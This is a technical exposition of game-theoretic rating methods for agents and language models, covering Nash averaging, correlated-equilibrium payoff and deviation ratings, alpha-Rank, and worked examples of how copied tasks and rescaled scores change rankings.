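For a larger example, Marris and colleagues used results from the 2018/19 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. In the two-player version, each player picks a club and receives that club's win rate against the other player's club as the payoff. Liverpool had a winning record against every club except Manchester City, while City was only even with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea.

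The equilibrium puts most of its probability on City and the three clubs in this cycle, which all get the same rating. As the tolerance falls from the plain mean towards zero, Newcastle climbs the ranking, as do Leicester and Crystal Palace, which finished in the middle of the actual table. Marris and colleagues consider this appropriate because these clubs could trouble City, which could trouble Liverpool. But each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so a single result can create or break such a cycle.

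They also tried league points as payoffs, with 3 for a win and 1 for a draw. This makes the game general-sum, because a win and a loss together are worth more than two draws. The CCE had the highest expected payoff of the solutions they tested, and the Nash equilibrium they tested had the lowest, below even the uniform distribution. Players in a CCE can raise their payoffs by coordinating on pairs of clubs whose matches produce a winner, but it is hard to see why this should affect a judgement of how good the clubs are.

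A three-player version adds a location player, who chooses home or away and gets a point if the club playing there wins. The other two players choose the home club and the away club, and each gets a point if their club wins. At a tolerance of 0.1, on the scale from equilibrium to plain mean, home is rated above away for the location player, as expected. Leicester and Crystal Palace are the top-rated away clubs. The location player's choice doesn't affect the clubs' payoffs, so this is a limited test of how the method handles three players whose interests interact.

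#### Learning agents

The reinforcement-learning experiments followed agents while they trained against one another. The eight types of agent included one that acted at random, DQN, several actor-critic methods and a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for poker-like games. Marris and colleagues trained a separate copy of each type for each player's role, giving 16 agents for a two-player game and 24 for a three-player game. At the start of each game, they drew a type at random for every player and told the agents which types they faced.

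The two games were Sheriff, a two-player game about smuggling and bribery, and a three-player version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. Both were general-sum. In each game, the CCE ratings grouped several agents together during training, while the plain means kept them apart. Marris and colleagues interpret this as agents learning strategies that form cycles, and call the ratings a fairer description of relative strength. They had no independent measure of strength to test this. Since equilibrium ratings tend to group strategies anyway, the grouping alone is weak evidence that the ratings were more accurate.

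### Why agents against tasks gives Nash averaging again

The agent-versus-task game has two players and is zero-sum, and there correlation achieves nothing. Take any CCE $\sigma$ of the game on a score matrix $S$. Let $p$ and $q$ be its marginal distributions over agents and tasks, and let $u$ be the expected score. An agent player who commits to agent $i$ faces the task mix $q$, and a task player who commits to task $j$ faces the agent mix $p$. The CCE inequalities therefore become

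$$\sum_j S_{ij}\, q_j \le u \;\text{ for every agent } i, \qquad \sum_i p_i\, S_{ij} \ge u \;\text{ for every task } j$$

Averaging the first inequality over agents with weights $p$ gives $p^\top S q \le u$. Averaging the second over tasks with weights $q$ gives $p^\top S q \ge u$. So $p^\top S q = u$, and independent players using $p$ and $q$ would also get an expected score of $u$. By the first inequality, no agent does better than $u$ against $q$, and by the second, no task brings the score below $u$ against $p$. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so $p$ and $q$ form a Nash equilibrium and $u$ is the value of the game.

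*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) extends this result to approximate equilibria. If no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from the CCE, none can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by deviating from its marginals.

Choosing the maximum-entropy equilibrium then removes the correlation. Among all joint distributions with given marginals, the one in which the players choose independently has the highest entropy. Here that distribution is a Nash equilibrium and therefore a CCE, so the maximum-entropy CCE must be the product of its marginals. Its entropy is the sum of the marginals' entropies, so each marginal is the maximum-entropy Nash strategy, as in Nash averaging. The same argument works for CEs, since every Nash equilibrium is a CE and every CE is a CCE.

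For CCEs, the entropy rule is essential. In these games, exact Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs agree only in their marginals and expected scores, although Marris and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they are identical. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose the mediator chooses equally often between Rock against Scissors, Paper against Paper, and Scissors against Rock. Each player's marginal is one third on each strategy, so every fixed choice yields 0 on average. Obeying the mediator also yields 0, so the distribution is a CCE. But it would give the first player's Rock a rating of 1, Paper 0 and Scissors −1, even though the three strategies are perfectly symmetrical.

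An exact CE can't do this, because every agent it recommends has a rating equal to the value of the game, whichever CE the evaluator picks. Whatever a recommendation reveals about the task, some agent has an expected score of at least the value given that information, so the agent player must also get at least the value by following the recommendation. But the average over recommendations is exactly the value, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) also proves for every CE of such a game, so no recommended agent can be rated above it.

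Replacing the Nash equilibrium in the Atari re-analysis with a maximum-entropy CCE would therefore leave the same five agents tied at the top and the task player using the same five games. Lanctot and colleagues' criticisms of Nash averaging also apply to the CCE, including that it relies on a few difficult tasks and needs comparable scores.

Nash averaging and the CCE method can differ only in how they rate agents that the equilibrium never uses. Nash averaging rates these agents against the equilibrium mix of tasks, while the CCE method rates them by the limit of approximate equilibria, which may pair them with other tasks. Suppose agent A scores 20 on task 1 and 21 on task 2, while agent B scores 10 and 8. The equilibrium is A on task 1, so Nash averaging gives B a rating of 10. Under the CCE method, B's rating approaches 8 as the tolerance approaches zero. Nearly all of B's small probability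 falls on task 2, because pairing B with its worst task benefits the task player and so allows more probability on other combinations. The top of the ranking is unaffected, but the order of the weaker agents could change.

### Several agents and one environment

Correlation can matter when a game has three or more players or general-sum payoffs. An evaluator can create such a game by having two agents compete in an environment that a third player chooses. In an appendix, Marris and colleagues build a tennis example in which two players each pick Djokovic, Federer or Nadal, and a third picks the court surface. They use data from 144 matches between the three men from 2000 to 2020, of which 84 were on hard courts, 48 on clay and only 12 on grass.

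An average over matches, like Elo, favours whoever is best on hard courts. In the game, the surface player looks for close matches, because it gets the point if the match goes to a tiebreak and half a point if the winner leads by a single set. Otherwise the winner gets the whole point. If both competitors pick the same man, everyone gets nothing, so the two competitors have a reason to coordinate.

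Grass had the closest matches and received most of the probability, so the ratings depended mainly on results there, even though only a twelfth of the matches were played on grass. Djokovic came first. The example shows that an evaluator can give the task player a different aim from its usual one of making the agents do badly, but the problem of concentrating on few tasks remains.

### Whether ties hide too much

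Marris and colleagues use the term "grouping property" for the tendency to give strategies in a cycle equal or similar ratings, which they regard as an advantage. In their view, a rating should not separate strategies when each beats one and loses to another, because any order among them would depend on which opponents happened to be in the sample. If half the entrants in a rock-paper-scissors tournament play Rock, Paper will have the best average, mainly because so many of its opponents play Rock.

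Marris and colleagues defended ties again in 2025, using a later CCE-based method on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Four models tied for first place, each strong on a different task. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The researchers argue that, without further assumptions about which tasks matter, it is better to report that several models are strong in different ways than to force them into an order.

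Someone choosing an agent often has further information, such as which opponents to expect, and equilibrium ratings can hide differences that matter to them. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game, Rock gets 0.567 on average against a random opponent and Scissors gets 0.4, yet their equilibrium ratings tie at 0.5. Those ratings measure how well a strategy does when the opponents are also choosing well. Benchmark tasks don't adapt to defeat the agents, so average performance on the tasks a user expects is often more relevant.

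A tie can also depend on the choice of equilibrium. Liu and colleagues rated 17 language models on 500 prompts in a three-player game. The top three models tied for first place under the CCE they selected, but the Nash equilibrium they selected ranked them in a definite order. Because both ratings used the same data, the tie doesn't by itself show that the models are equally good.

It helps to report more than the overall rating. For LiveBench, Marris and colleagues also broke down each model's rating by task, so a reader who mainly needs a model for coding can see which of the four tied models codes best.

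## Deviation ratings: a correlated-equilibrium rating that ignores copies

The tie among four models on LiveBench came from deviation ratings, which Marris and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their 2022 payoff ratings already handled any number of players and any payoffs, but copies of a strategy could distort them. Deviation ratings are also based on coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), but copies don't affect the ratings.

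### How a copy can change a payoff rating

In Nash averaging, a copy can change the ratings only of agents below the top tie. In a game that isn't zero-sum, a copy can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent X scores 2 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, while agent Y scores 0 on task 1 and 2 on task 2. The agent player receives the score, and the task player always receives 0, so the task player gains nothing by making the agents fail.

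Of this game's many CCEs, the maximum-entropy rule selects the uniform distribution, which gives both agents a payoff rating of 1. If someone copies task 1, two of the three tasks suit X. The uniform distribution is then no longer an equilibrium, because the agent player would gain by always choosing X. The most even distribution that is still an equilibrium rates X at 1.33 and Y at 1. Copying task 2 instead puts Y ahead by the same margin.

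A task player who wanted low scores would prevent this by giving half the weight to each kind of task, however many copies there were. That protection is lost with a third player, even if the payoffs sum to zero, because adding a player who makes no choices and absorbs the others' gains and losses makes any two-player game zero-sum without changing its equilibria.

Ratings based on Nash equilibria have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −12 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and both choices are rated −1/12.

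If both drivers have a second copy of "straight", an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves and the other picks at random between the two copies has slightly higher entropy, 0.693 against 0.689. For the driver who always swerves, the ratings become −1 for swerving and −12 for going straight.

### Rating by deviation gains

Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by no longer selecting a particular equilibrium. They select the values of the deviation gains instead. Player $p$'s deviation gain for strategy $b$ is what the player would gain on average by committing to $b$ instead of following the mediator's recommendations:

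$$\delta_p(b) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(b, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

A distribution $\sigma$ is a CCE exactly when no deviation gain is above zero. The deviation rating of a strategy is its gain under the strictest CCE, the one that makes deviation gains as low as possible. A rating of −1 means that committing to the strategy would lower the player's average payoff by 1, and no rating can be above zero.

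A series of linear programs finds the ratings:

1. Find the joint distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Some strategies' gains prevent the maximum from falling any further. Record this level as their rating and hold their gains there from now on.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

Each round solves

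$$\min_{\sigma,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_p(b) \le t \;\text{ for unrated strategies}, \qquad \delta_p(b) = r_p(b) \;\text{ for rated ones},$$

where $\sigma$ must be a probability distribution.

In the example with X and Y, the task player's payoff is always 0, so the gain for each task is 0 under any distribution. The first round therefore ends with both tasks rated 0. The second round minimizes the agents' gains by pairing X with task 1 half the time and Y with task 2 the other half. The agent player then gets 2, while committing to either agent would yield only 1, so both agents are rated −1.

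The procedure always produces ratings, because every game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a CCE. The ratings are also unique, even when a round's linear program has several optimal distributions. The maximum gain is the same under all of them, and any gain that prevents the maximum from being lower equals it under each one. Each round rates at least one strategy, so there are at most as many rounds as strategies.

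A copy of a strategy gives every player the same payoffs as the original, so the two have the same deviation gain. The copy adds new combinations of strategies, but moving probability from a combination with the original to the matching one with the copy changes nobody's gain. The larger game therefore allows the same sets of gains as before, except that the original's gain appears twice. This repetition doesn't change the largest gain, so every rating stays the same.

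| | Payoff rating of X | Payoff rating of Y | Deviation rating of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| With a copy of task 1 | 1.33 | 1 | −1 |
| With a copy of task 2 | 1 | 1.33 | −1 |

Copying agent A moved C above D under Nash averaging. Deviation ratings also fix this flaw, giving C and D −1.48 each with or without the copy. Marris and colleagues state that in two-player zero-sum games, their rating equals the Nash average minus the value of the game. That is true when the equilibrium is unique, but it fails here, where the value is 0 and the Nash averages were −1.50 and −1.45. With several equilibria, the two methods can disagree about agents below the top tie.

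Although deviation ratings ignore copies, a tiny change in the results of one nearly even pairing can still make them jump, as in Nash averaging.

### Dominated strategies, shifts and scales

A strategy's deviation gain is its expected payoff against the other players' choices, minus the player's expected payoff from following the recommendations. All of a player's strategies are therefore compared against the same opponent play, whereas a payoff rating measures each strategy only when the mediator recommends it.

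A strategy therefore never ranks below one that it dominates. In the modified version of Moulin and Vial's game, Top dominates Bottom, but the CCE payoff rating placed Bottom higher. The deviation rating places Top higher, at −1.83 compared with −3 for Bottom.

Marris and colleagues also prove a property they call mixture invariance. Adding an agent that chooses at random among existing agents leaves all other ratings unchanged, and the new agent's rating is the corresponding average of the ratings of the agents it chooses among. They illustrate this with a form of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose heavily if they make the same choice. When most agents in the population played something close to Paper, the plain mean favoured Scissors, but the deviation ratings stayed equal as long as the population contained the whole cycle.

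Deviation ratings provably stay the same when a player's payoffs shift by an amount that depends only on what the other players choose. Adding 100 points to every agent's score on one task can still change the ratings, however. The bonus is harmless for the agent player because it depends only on the task player's choice. But in the zero-sum game, the task player loses 100 points whenever it picks that task, which makes the task less attractive.

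It follows from the formula that multiplying all players' payoffs by the same positive number multiplies every rating by that number, so the order stays the same. Multiplying only one player's payoffs leaves the set of CCEs unchanged but can change which gains the procedure selects, because it compares gains across players. *Deviation Ratings* contains no proof about scaling.

Deviation ratings are not invariant to rescaling each task separately. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) proves a related result for Nash and correlated equilibria. Multiplying the agent player's payoffs on one task by ten doesn't change which agent is best on that task, but the corresponding equilibrium gives the task a tenth of its former weight relative to the others. In a zero-sum game, the task player's payoffs also change, and so do its preferences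 among tasks. Evaluators who use deviation ratings therefore still have to normalise the scores.

### Rating the language models of 2024

Marris and colleagues wanted to use data from Chatbot Arena, but there each prompt has a comparison of only two models, and their method needs results for all of them. They used LiveBench instead, with scores from August 2024. Two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. If $T(m,t)$ is the score of model $m$ on task $t$, the payoffs are

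$$G_A = T(m_A, t) - T(m_B, t), \qquad G_B = -G_A, \qquad G_T = |G_A|$$

The task player therefore looks for tasks that separate the two models. It gains nothing from a task that every model fails, which the task player in the zero-sum game would always choose.

Substituting these payoffs into the deviation gain gives a simple result. The score of the opposing model cancels out, and the rating of model $m$ becomes

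$$r_A(m) = \sum_t w_t\, T(m,t) - c$$

where $w_t$ is the total probability of task $t$ and $c$ is the same for every model. Even with three players, the method ranks models by a weighted mean of their task scores, just as Nash averaging does. The third player matters because it leads to different weights.

Simple averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings on this data. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. GPT-4o's strength was Connections, a word-grouping puzzle, and Llama's was the tasks outside the four that mattered most.

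Adding 100 points to every score on one task has no effect in this game, because the payoffs depend only on differences between scores. Multiplying that task's scores by ten does have an effect, because it makes the differences ten times as large. This attracts the task player to the task, whereas in the zero-sum game it drives the player away.

Liu and colleagues tested whether copied prompts can change a ranking. They used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and answers from 17 models available in mid-2024. In their three-player game, one player picks a prompt, the "king" picks a model, and the "rebel" picks a rival model. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which model's answer was better. The prompt player gets a higher payoff when one answer is judged more clearly better, and the rebel gets the worst possible payoff for picking the same model as the king.

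They also rated models by deviation gains, but still selected one equilibrium. That choice strongly affects the ratings in this game. They found 80 Nash equilibria in which no player randomises, including 16 in which the king always picks the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also computed 128 approximate equilibria with randomisation, each giving different ratings.

To select a Nash equilibrium, the method starts with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs. Giving every option the same probability would favour those with many copies, so the method first divides the probability equally among groups of identical options. This starting point also determines which CCE the method selects.

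On the original prompts, these equilibrium rankings were close to Elo, with a few models moving one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model's Elo rank fell considerably with 250 copies, but it stayed first in both equilibrium rankings even with 500. When they selected equilibria by ordinary entropy instead, the copies changed the rankings.

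The guarantee covers only exact copies. Small random changes to the copied prompts' payoffs shifted the equilibrium rankings gradually, even with 1,000 copies. Liu and colleagues caution that the judge may prefer its own answers, so Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality. The effect of the copies is more informative because every ranking used the same judge's decisions.

Their game also leaves a loophole for copies of models. If a developer entered one model under two names, the rebel could pick the second name and avoid the penalty for matching the king. The second entry would then not count as an exact copy in the game, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. The LiveBench game has no such penalty, so a renamed model would get the same rating as the original and leave the other ratings unchanged.

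### Costs and alternatives

The payoff table grows quickly when every pair of models is compared on every prompt. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so 500 prompts with eight judgements each require 544,000 judgements. An eighteenth model would add 68,000. Liu and colleagues report that their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling further would be difficult. The LiveBench game takes much less work to set up because Marris and colleagues calculated its payoffs from an ordinary score matrix.

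A linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but computing deviation ratings requires solving many in sequence. A game with 500 prompts and two players who each choose among 17 models has 144,500 combinations and could need 534 rounds. Rounding errors can accumulate because each round depends on the values fixed in earlier ones. Marris and colleagues reduce the work by merging combinations that have the same effect on every gain.

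The evaluator's choice of game also affects the result. Marris and colleagues rated 20 Atari agents using two games, after rescaling each Atari game's scores to run from 0 to 1. In a zero-sum game between an agent player and a task player, four agents tied for first. In a three-player game, where two agent players competed and the task player looked for differences between them, only three agents tied for first: Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2. The human ranked 18th by simple average but seventh in the three-player game. Both games used the same scores, so the data can't be used to determine which ranking is right.

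In both three-player games, tasks and prompts get more weight when they separate strong models. Liu and colleagues found that a small subset of the prompts largely determined their model ratings. A common request that every good model handles equally well would have almost no effect on the ratings, however many users depend on it. The same weighting produces ties at the top, because the equilibrium balances tasks that favour different models.

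Marris and colleagues simulated whether selecting agents by these ratings produces better ones. They started with populations of eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In three-player Kuhn poker, selection by either mean payoff or deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, the general-sum smuggling game, only selection by deviation ratings did. The test somewhat favours deviation ratings because it measures distance to equilibrium by deviation gains. Average payoffs didn't improve under either method.

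In later work, some of the same researchers try to avoid the remaining problems by replacing payoffs with rankings (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026, *Nash without Numbers*). Each player ranks its options for every combination of the others' choices. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by how likely that combination is, and the player's best response is the option that wins under a voting rule.

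For Atari, each agent received one of four grades per game, according to which quarter of the agents it ranked in, so stretching one game's scores has no effect. Rainbow was the strongest of the older Atari agents under this method, even when the games were chosen adversarially. But the grades ignore differences within a quarter, and copies of an agent can shift the boundaries between quarters. With some voting rules, even an adversarial two-player game can turn into a general-sum one, which again makes Nash equilibria hard to compute.

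Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, handle near-copies without using a game. They represent each prompt's text as a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and give less weight to prompts whose directions are shared by many others. Exact copies can still change a rating, but with scores from 0 to 1 and vectors of 768 dimensions, even an unlimited number of copies of one prompt changes a model's rating by at most about 0.0013.

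Deviation ratings treat two prompts as copies if every model gets the same results on both, even if the prompts test unrelated skills. Spectral ratings instead use the similarity of the texts, so a reworded question loses weight even if the new wording changes which models get it right.

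## How rescaling scores and copying tasks change each ranking: a worked example

Every method that uses the agent-versus-task game needs scores on a common scale. A game with three agents and two tasks shows why. Agents are scored by success rate on task T1 and by points on task T2.

| Agent | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 200 |
| B | 0.4 | 800 |
| C | 0.6 | 500 |

A is the best agent on T1 and the worst on T2. B is the reverse, and C is in the middle on both.

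### Raw scores

The highest score on T1 is 0.9 and the lowest on T2 is 200, so the task player picks T1 whichever agent the other player picks. The agent player's best reply to T1 is A, so A and T1 form the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent's Nash average is therefore its score on T1, which is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for C and 0.4 for B.

Alpha-Rank also puts A first. The task player gains by switching from T2 to T1, whichever agent is in play. On T1, the agent player gains by switching to A. Neither player can gain by leaving the combination of A and T1, so Alpha-Rank gives it all the mass.

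As with Skiing in the Atari data, the task with the lowest scores determines both results. Ranking by the plain mean instead puts B first with 400.2 and A last with 100.5.

### Dividing T2 by 1,000

Dividing the T2 scores by 1,000 gives 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. If the task player picks T1 with probability $q$, A's expected score is $0.2 + 0.7q$, B's is $0.8 - 0.4q$ and C's is $0.5 + 0.1q$. A and B are equal at $q = 6/11$, where both score 0.582 and C scores 0.555. If the agent player picks A with probability 4/11 and B with probability 7/11, both tasks also yield 0.582, so neither player can gain by changing. Nash averaging therefore ties A and B, with C slightly behind.

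The alpha-Rank response graph has six nodes, one for each agent-task pair. The table lists every arrow leaving each node.

| Combination | Agent player gains by switching to | Task player gains by switching to |
|---|---|---|
| A on T1 | none | T2 |
| A on T2 | B or C | none |
| B on T1 | A or C | none |
| B on T2 | none | T1 |
| C on T1 | A | T2 |
| C on T2 | B | none |

The main loop runs from A on T1 to A on T2, B on T2, B on T1 and back to A on T1. The other arrows pass through C. You can get from any node to any other by following the arrows, so the whole graph is a single sink component.

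Three mutations are possible from each node, two to another agent and one to the other task. When $\alpha$ is large, the walk therefore follows each arrow with probability 1/3. In the stationary distribution, the flow out of each node equals the flow into it. Let $a_1$ be the mass of A on T1, $a_2$ the mass of A on T2, and so on. The factor 1/3 cancels, which leaves

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= b_1 + c_1 & \qquad 2a_2 &= a_1 \\
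2b_1 &= b_2 & \qquad b_2 &= a_2 + c_2 \\
2c_1 &= b_1 & \qquad c_2 &= a_2 + c_1
\end{aligned}
$$

In each equation, the coefficient on the left is the number of arrows leaving the node, and the terms on the right correspond to the nodes whose arrows enter it. Setting $c_1 = 2$ gives $b_1 = 4$, $b_2 = 8$, $a_1 = 6$, $a_2 = 3$ and $c_2 = 5$. The six values add up to 28, so dividing each by 28 gives the masses.

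| Agent | On T1 | On T2 | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6/28 | 3/28 | 9/28 (0.321) |
| B | 4/28 | 8/28 | 3/7 (0.429) |
| C | 2/28 | 5/28 | 1/4 (0.250) |

B now comes first. The OpenSpiel documentation for Alpha-Rank (Omidshafiei et al.) sets $\alpha$ to 100 in its examples. That is large enough here because even a mutant with the smallest gain in the graph, 0.1, takes over a population of 50 with a probability above 0.9999.

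### Min-max scaling

Min-max scaling sets the worst agent's score on each task to 0 and the best agent's to 1. A then scores 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, B scores 0 on T1 and 1 on T2, and C scores 0.4 on T1 and 0.5 on T2. At the Nash equilibrium, the task player chooses each task with probability 0.5. A and B tie again, with an average score of 0.5, and C averages 0.45.

In the response graph, only one arrow changes. C's lower score was on T2 after the division by 1,000, but it is on T1 after min-max scaling. The arrow between C's two nodes therefore points from T2 to T1, which changes two of the balance equations:

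$$c_1 = b_1 + c_2, \qquad 2c_2 = a_2$$

The solution now gives A a mass of 3/7, B 9/28 and C 1/4. A and B have swapped ranks, although neither agent's own arrows have changed. The arrow between C's nodes now leads towards T1, where A is the best agent, instead of T2, where B is.

Subtracting the minimum reverses the arrow. If an evaluator only divides each task's scores by their range, C scores 1.2 on T1 and 0.833 on T2, so T2 is still the harder task for C. Subtracting each task's lowest rescaled score then lowers C's result by 0.8 on T1, to 0.4, but by only 0.333 on T2, to 0.5, so T1 becomes the harder task.

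Adding an agent D that scores 0 on both tasks reverses the ranking again. The minimum on each task falls to 0, so C's rescaled scores become 0.667 on T1 and 0.625 on T2. T2 is again the task on which C scores lower, so B returns to first place with 3/7 of the mass, while D gets none. Jordan and colleagues wanted evaluations to be robust to the addition of poor algorithms, but alpha-Rank with min-max scaling is not robust to that here. Nash averaging still ties A and B at 0.681, with C at 0.649.

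### Every possible divisor

Dividing by 1,000 was an arbitrary choice. The next table shows what happens for other divisors when T1 stays as it is.

| T2 scores divided by | Top under Nash averaging | Alpha-Rank masses |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 222 | A | A 1, B 0, C 0 |
| 222 to 833 | A and B tie | A 0.429, B 0.321, C 0.250 |
| 833 to 2,000 | A and B tie | A 0.321, B 0.429, C 0.250 |
| More than 2,000 | B | A 0, B 1, C 0 |

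Each boundary is the divisor at which the two tasks are equally hard for one agent. The boundary is at 222 for A, 833 for C and 2,000 for B. No arrow changes between boundaries, so the alpha-Rank masses stay constant there and jump at each boundary.

Nash averaging is steadier for divisors between 222 and 2,000, because the task player's probabilities adjust to offset the change of unit. A leads B by 0.5 on T1, and B leads A by 600 raw points on T2. The equilibrium makes these two leads cancel, so one point on T1 counts as much as 1,200 raw points on T2, whatever the divisor. With T2 converted at that rate, A and B both total 1.067 and C totals 1.017. Min-max scaling gives the same tie for the same reason.

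This compensation works only while the same agents and tasks remain in the equilibrium. Below 222 or above 2,000, one task drops out and a single agent wins. On a large benchmark, rescaling can also add some tasks to the equilibrium and remove others.

### Mass and expected score can disagree

Alpha-Rank's distribution also gives a weight to each task. In the version divided by 1,000, the masses on T1 add up to 3/7 and those on T2 to 4/7. Jordan and colleagues ranked algorithms by their expected scores against such weights. Here A's expected score is

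$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

The same calculation gives 0.629 for B and 0.543 for C. This ranks the agents B, C, A, whereas ranking them by mass gives B, A, C. A payoff rating, which averages an agent's scores only over the tasks it is paired with in the joint distribution, gives a third result.

| Agent | Mass | Expected score against the task weights | Payoff rating |
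|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.321 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.429 | 0.629 | 0.667 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.543 | 0.529 |

A's payoff rating is much higher than its expected score because the walk tends to reach A on T1, where A is strong. Two thirds of A's mass is on that task. B likewise has two thirds of its mass on T2, which is why the two agents tie.

Rescaling a task can also reorder the expected scores without changing the masses. Dividing the scores on T2 by 1,800 instead of 1,000 leaves every arrow, mass and task weight unchanged. But B's score on T2 falls from 0.8 to 0.444, and the expected scores become 0.449 for A, 0.425 for B and 0.416 for C, which moves A from last place to first. Jordan and colleagues' performance percentiles avoid this dependence on units.

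### Copying a task

Suppose we add an exact copy of T1 to the version divided by 1,000. The task player can split its probability of 6/11 between the two copies in any way, but the Nash equilibrium is otherwise unique. The maximum-entropy rule gives each copy 3/11, and the ratings stay at 0.582 for A and B and 0.555 for C.

Alpha-Rank treats the copy as another possible mutation. The graph now has nine nodes. A tie between the two versions of T1 allows moves in both directions, but these cancel because the copies have equal mass. If $a_1$, $b_1$ and $c_1$ stand for the mass on each copy, the balance equations become

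$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= b_1 + c_1 & \qquad 2a_2 &= 2a_1 \\
2b_1 &= b_2 & \qquad 2b_2 &= a_2 + c_2 \\
2c_1 &= b_1 & \qquad c_2 &= a_2 + 2c_1
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution gives A a mass of 0.375, B 0.333 and C 0.292, so A overtakes B. B's mass falls because the walk leaves the state (B, T2) only when the task player switches to T1, which happens twice as often with two versions of T1.

More copies move the masses further in the same direction. With $k$ identical versions of T1, the masses of A, B and C are in the ratio $4.5k : 2k + 4 : 3.5k$.

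| Versions of T1 | A | B | C | Total weight of T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.321 | 0.429 | 0.250 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.294 | 0.309 | 0.529 |
| Very many | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.350 | 0.600 |

With three versions, B ranks last. Alpha-Rank's task weights are less sensitive to the number of versions than those of a plain mean, which would give T1 a weight of 0.75 with three versions and nearly 1 with a very large number. Alpha-Rank never gives T1 a weight above 0.6, because the walk can leave A on T1 only by going to T2.

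An inexact copy of T1 can have the same effect. If the copy is very slightly easier than T1 for every agent, the walk moves from the copy to T1 but not back. The agents' total masses are still 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292, because moving between the two versions changes neither the agent nor the other switches available. The same is true of any variant that ranks the agents in the same order as T1 and is harder or easier than T2 for the same agents as T1.

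Jordan and colleagues required that no algorithm benefit from doing well on an over-represented group of environments, but the weights they took from alpha-Rank don't guarantee this. Nash weights would have met the requirement for exact copies of environments whenever the original equilibrium was unique.

Copying an agent also changes alpha-Rank's result. With two copies of A and the original two tasks, B has a mass of 0.4, while C and the two copies of A have 0.2 each. Before the copying, A was clearly ahead of C. An evaluator who recognises the copies and adds their masses together gets 0.4 for A, level with B, which still differs from the result before the copying.

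Cloned agents can make other ranking methods less accurate too. In a 2026 test, Lanctot and colleagues added eight clones to a pool of eight agents and measured only how well each method ranked the original eight. Errors generally rose, especially for the top three places.

### Why the unit cancels for agents but not for tasks

Suppose an evaluator multiplies all the scores on task $j$ by a positive number $\lambda_j$. When the agent player considers switching from agent $i$ to agent $k$ on that task, it compares

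$$\lambda_j S_{kj} \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda_j S_{ij}$$

The factor appears on both sides, so the better agent is the same as before. When the task player considers switching from task $j$ to task $l$ against agent $i$, it compares

$$\lambda_l S_{il} \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda_j S_{ij}$$

Now the answer depends on the ratio of the two factors. The task player has to decide whether 0.6 on T1 is a worse result for C than 500 on T2, which requires a common scale for the two tasks.

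If all scores are positive, dividing one task's scores by a large enough number makes that task the hardest for every agent. The task player then always picks it, and the best agent on that task ranks first under both Nash averaging and alpha-Rank. Whoever chooses the scale could therefore put any agent first if it leads on at least one task. Replacing the Nash equilibrium with another solution concept doesn't avoid the problem, and Lanctot and colleagues observe that alpha-Rank also requires normalised scores in this game.

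A benchmark needs a ranking that stays the same when each task is rescaled separately, but the invariance results of Omidshafiei and colleagues and of Marris and colleagues concern one scale for each player. Omidshafiei and colleagues point out that the random walk on a sink component is unchanged by any positive affine transformation of the payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant). Marris and colleagues make a similar statement about selecting the maximum-entropy CCE.

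Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, works out exactly which changes are always safe. If $u_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, the new payoff must have the form

$$u_p'(a_p, a_{-p}) = \lambda_p\, u_p(a_p, a_{-p}) + c_p(a_{-p}), \qquad \lambda_p > 0$$

A single factor $\lambda_p$ multiplies all of player $p$'s payoffs. The added amount $c_p$ may depend on the other players' choices, but not on player $p$'s own choice. Tewolde proves that no other way of converting payoffs one at a time preserves the Nash equilibria of every game, though other changes may preserve them in particular games.

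Dividing T2's scores by 1,000 doesn't have this form, because it multiplies the agent player's payoffs by 1 on T1 and by 1/1,000 on T2. Subtracting a different minimum from each task's scores doesn't have it either, because the change in the task player's payoff depends on which task it chooses, as it does with adding 100 points to one task.

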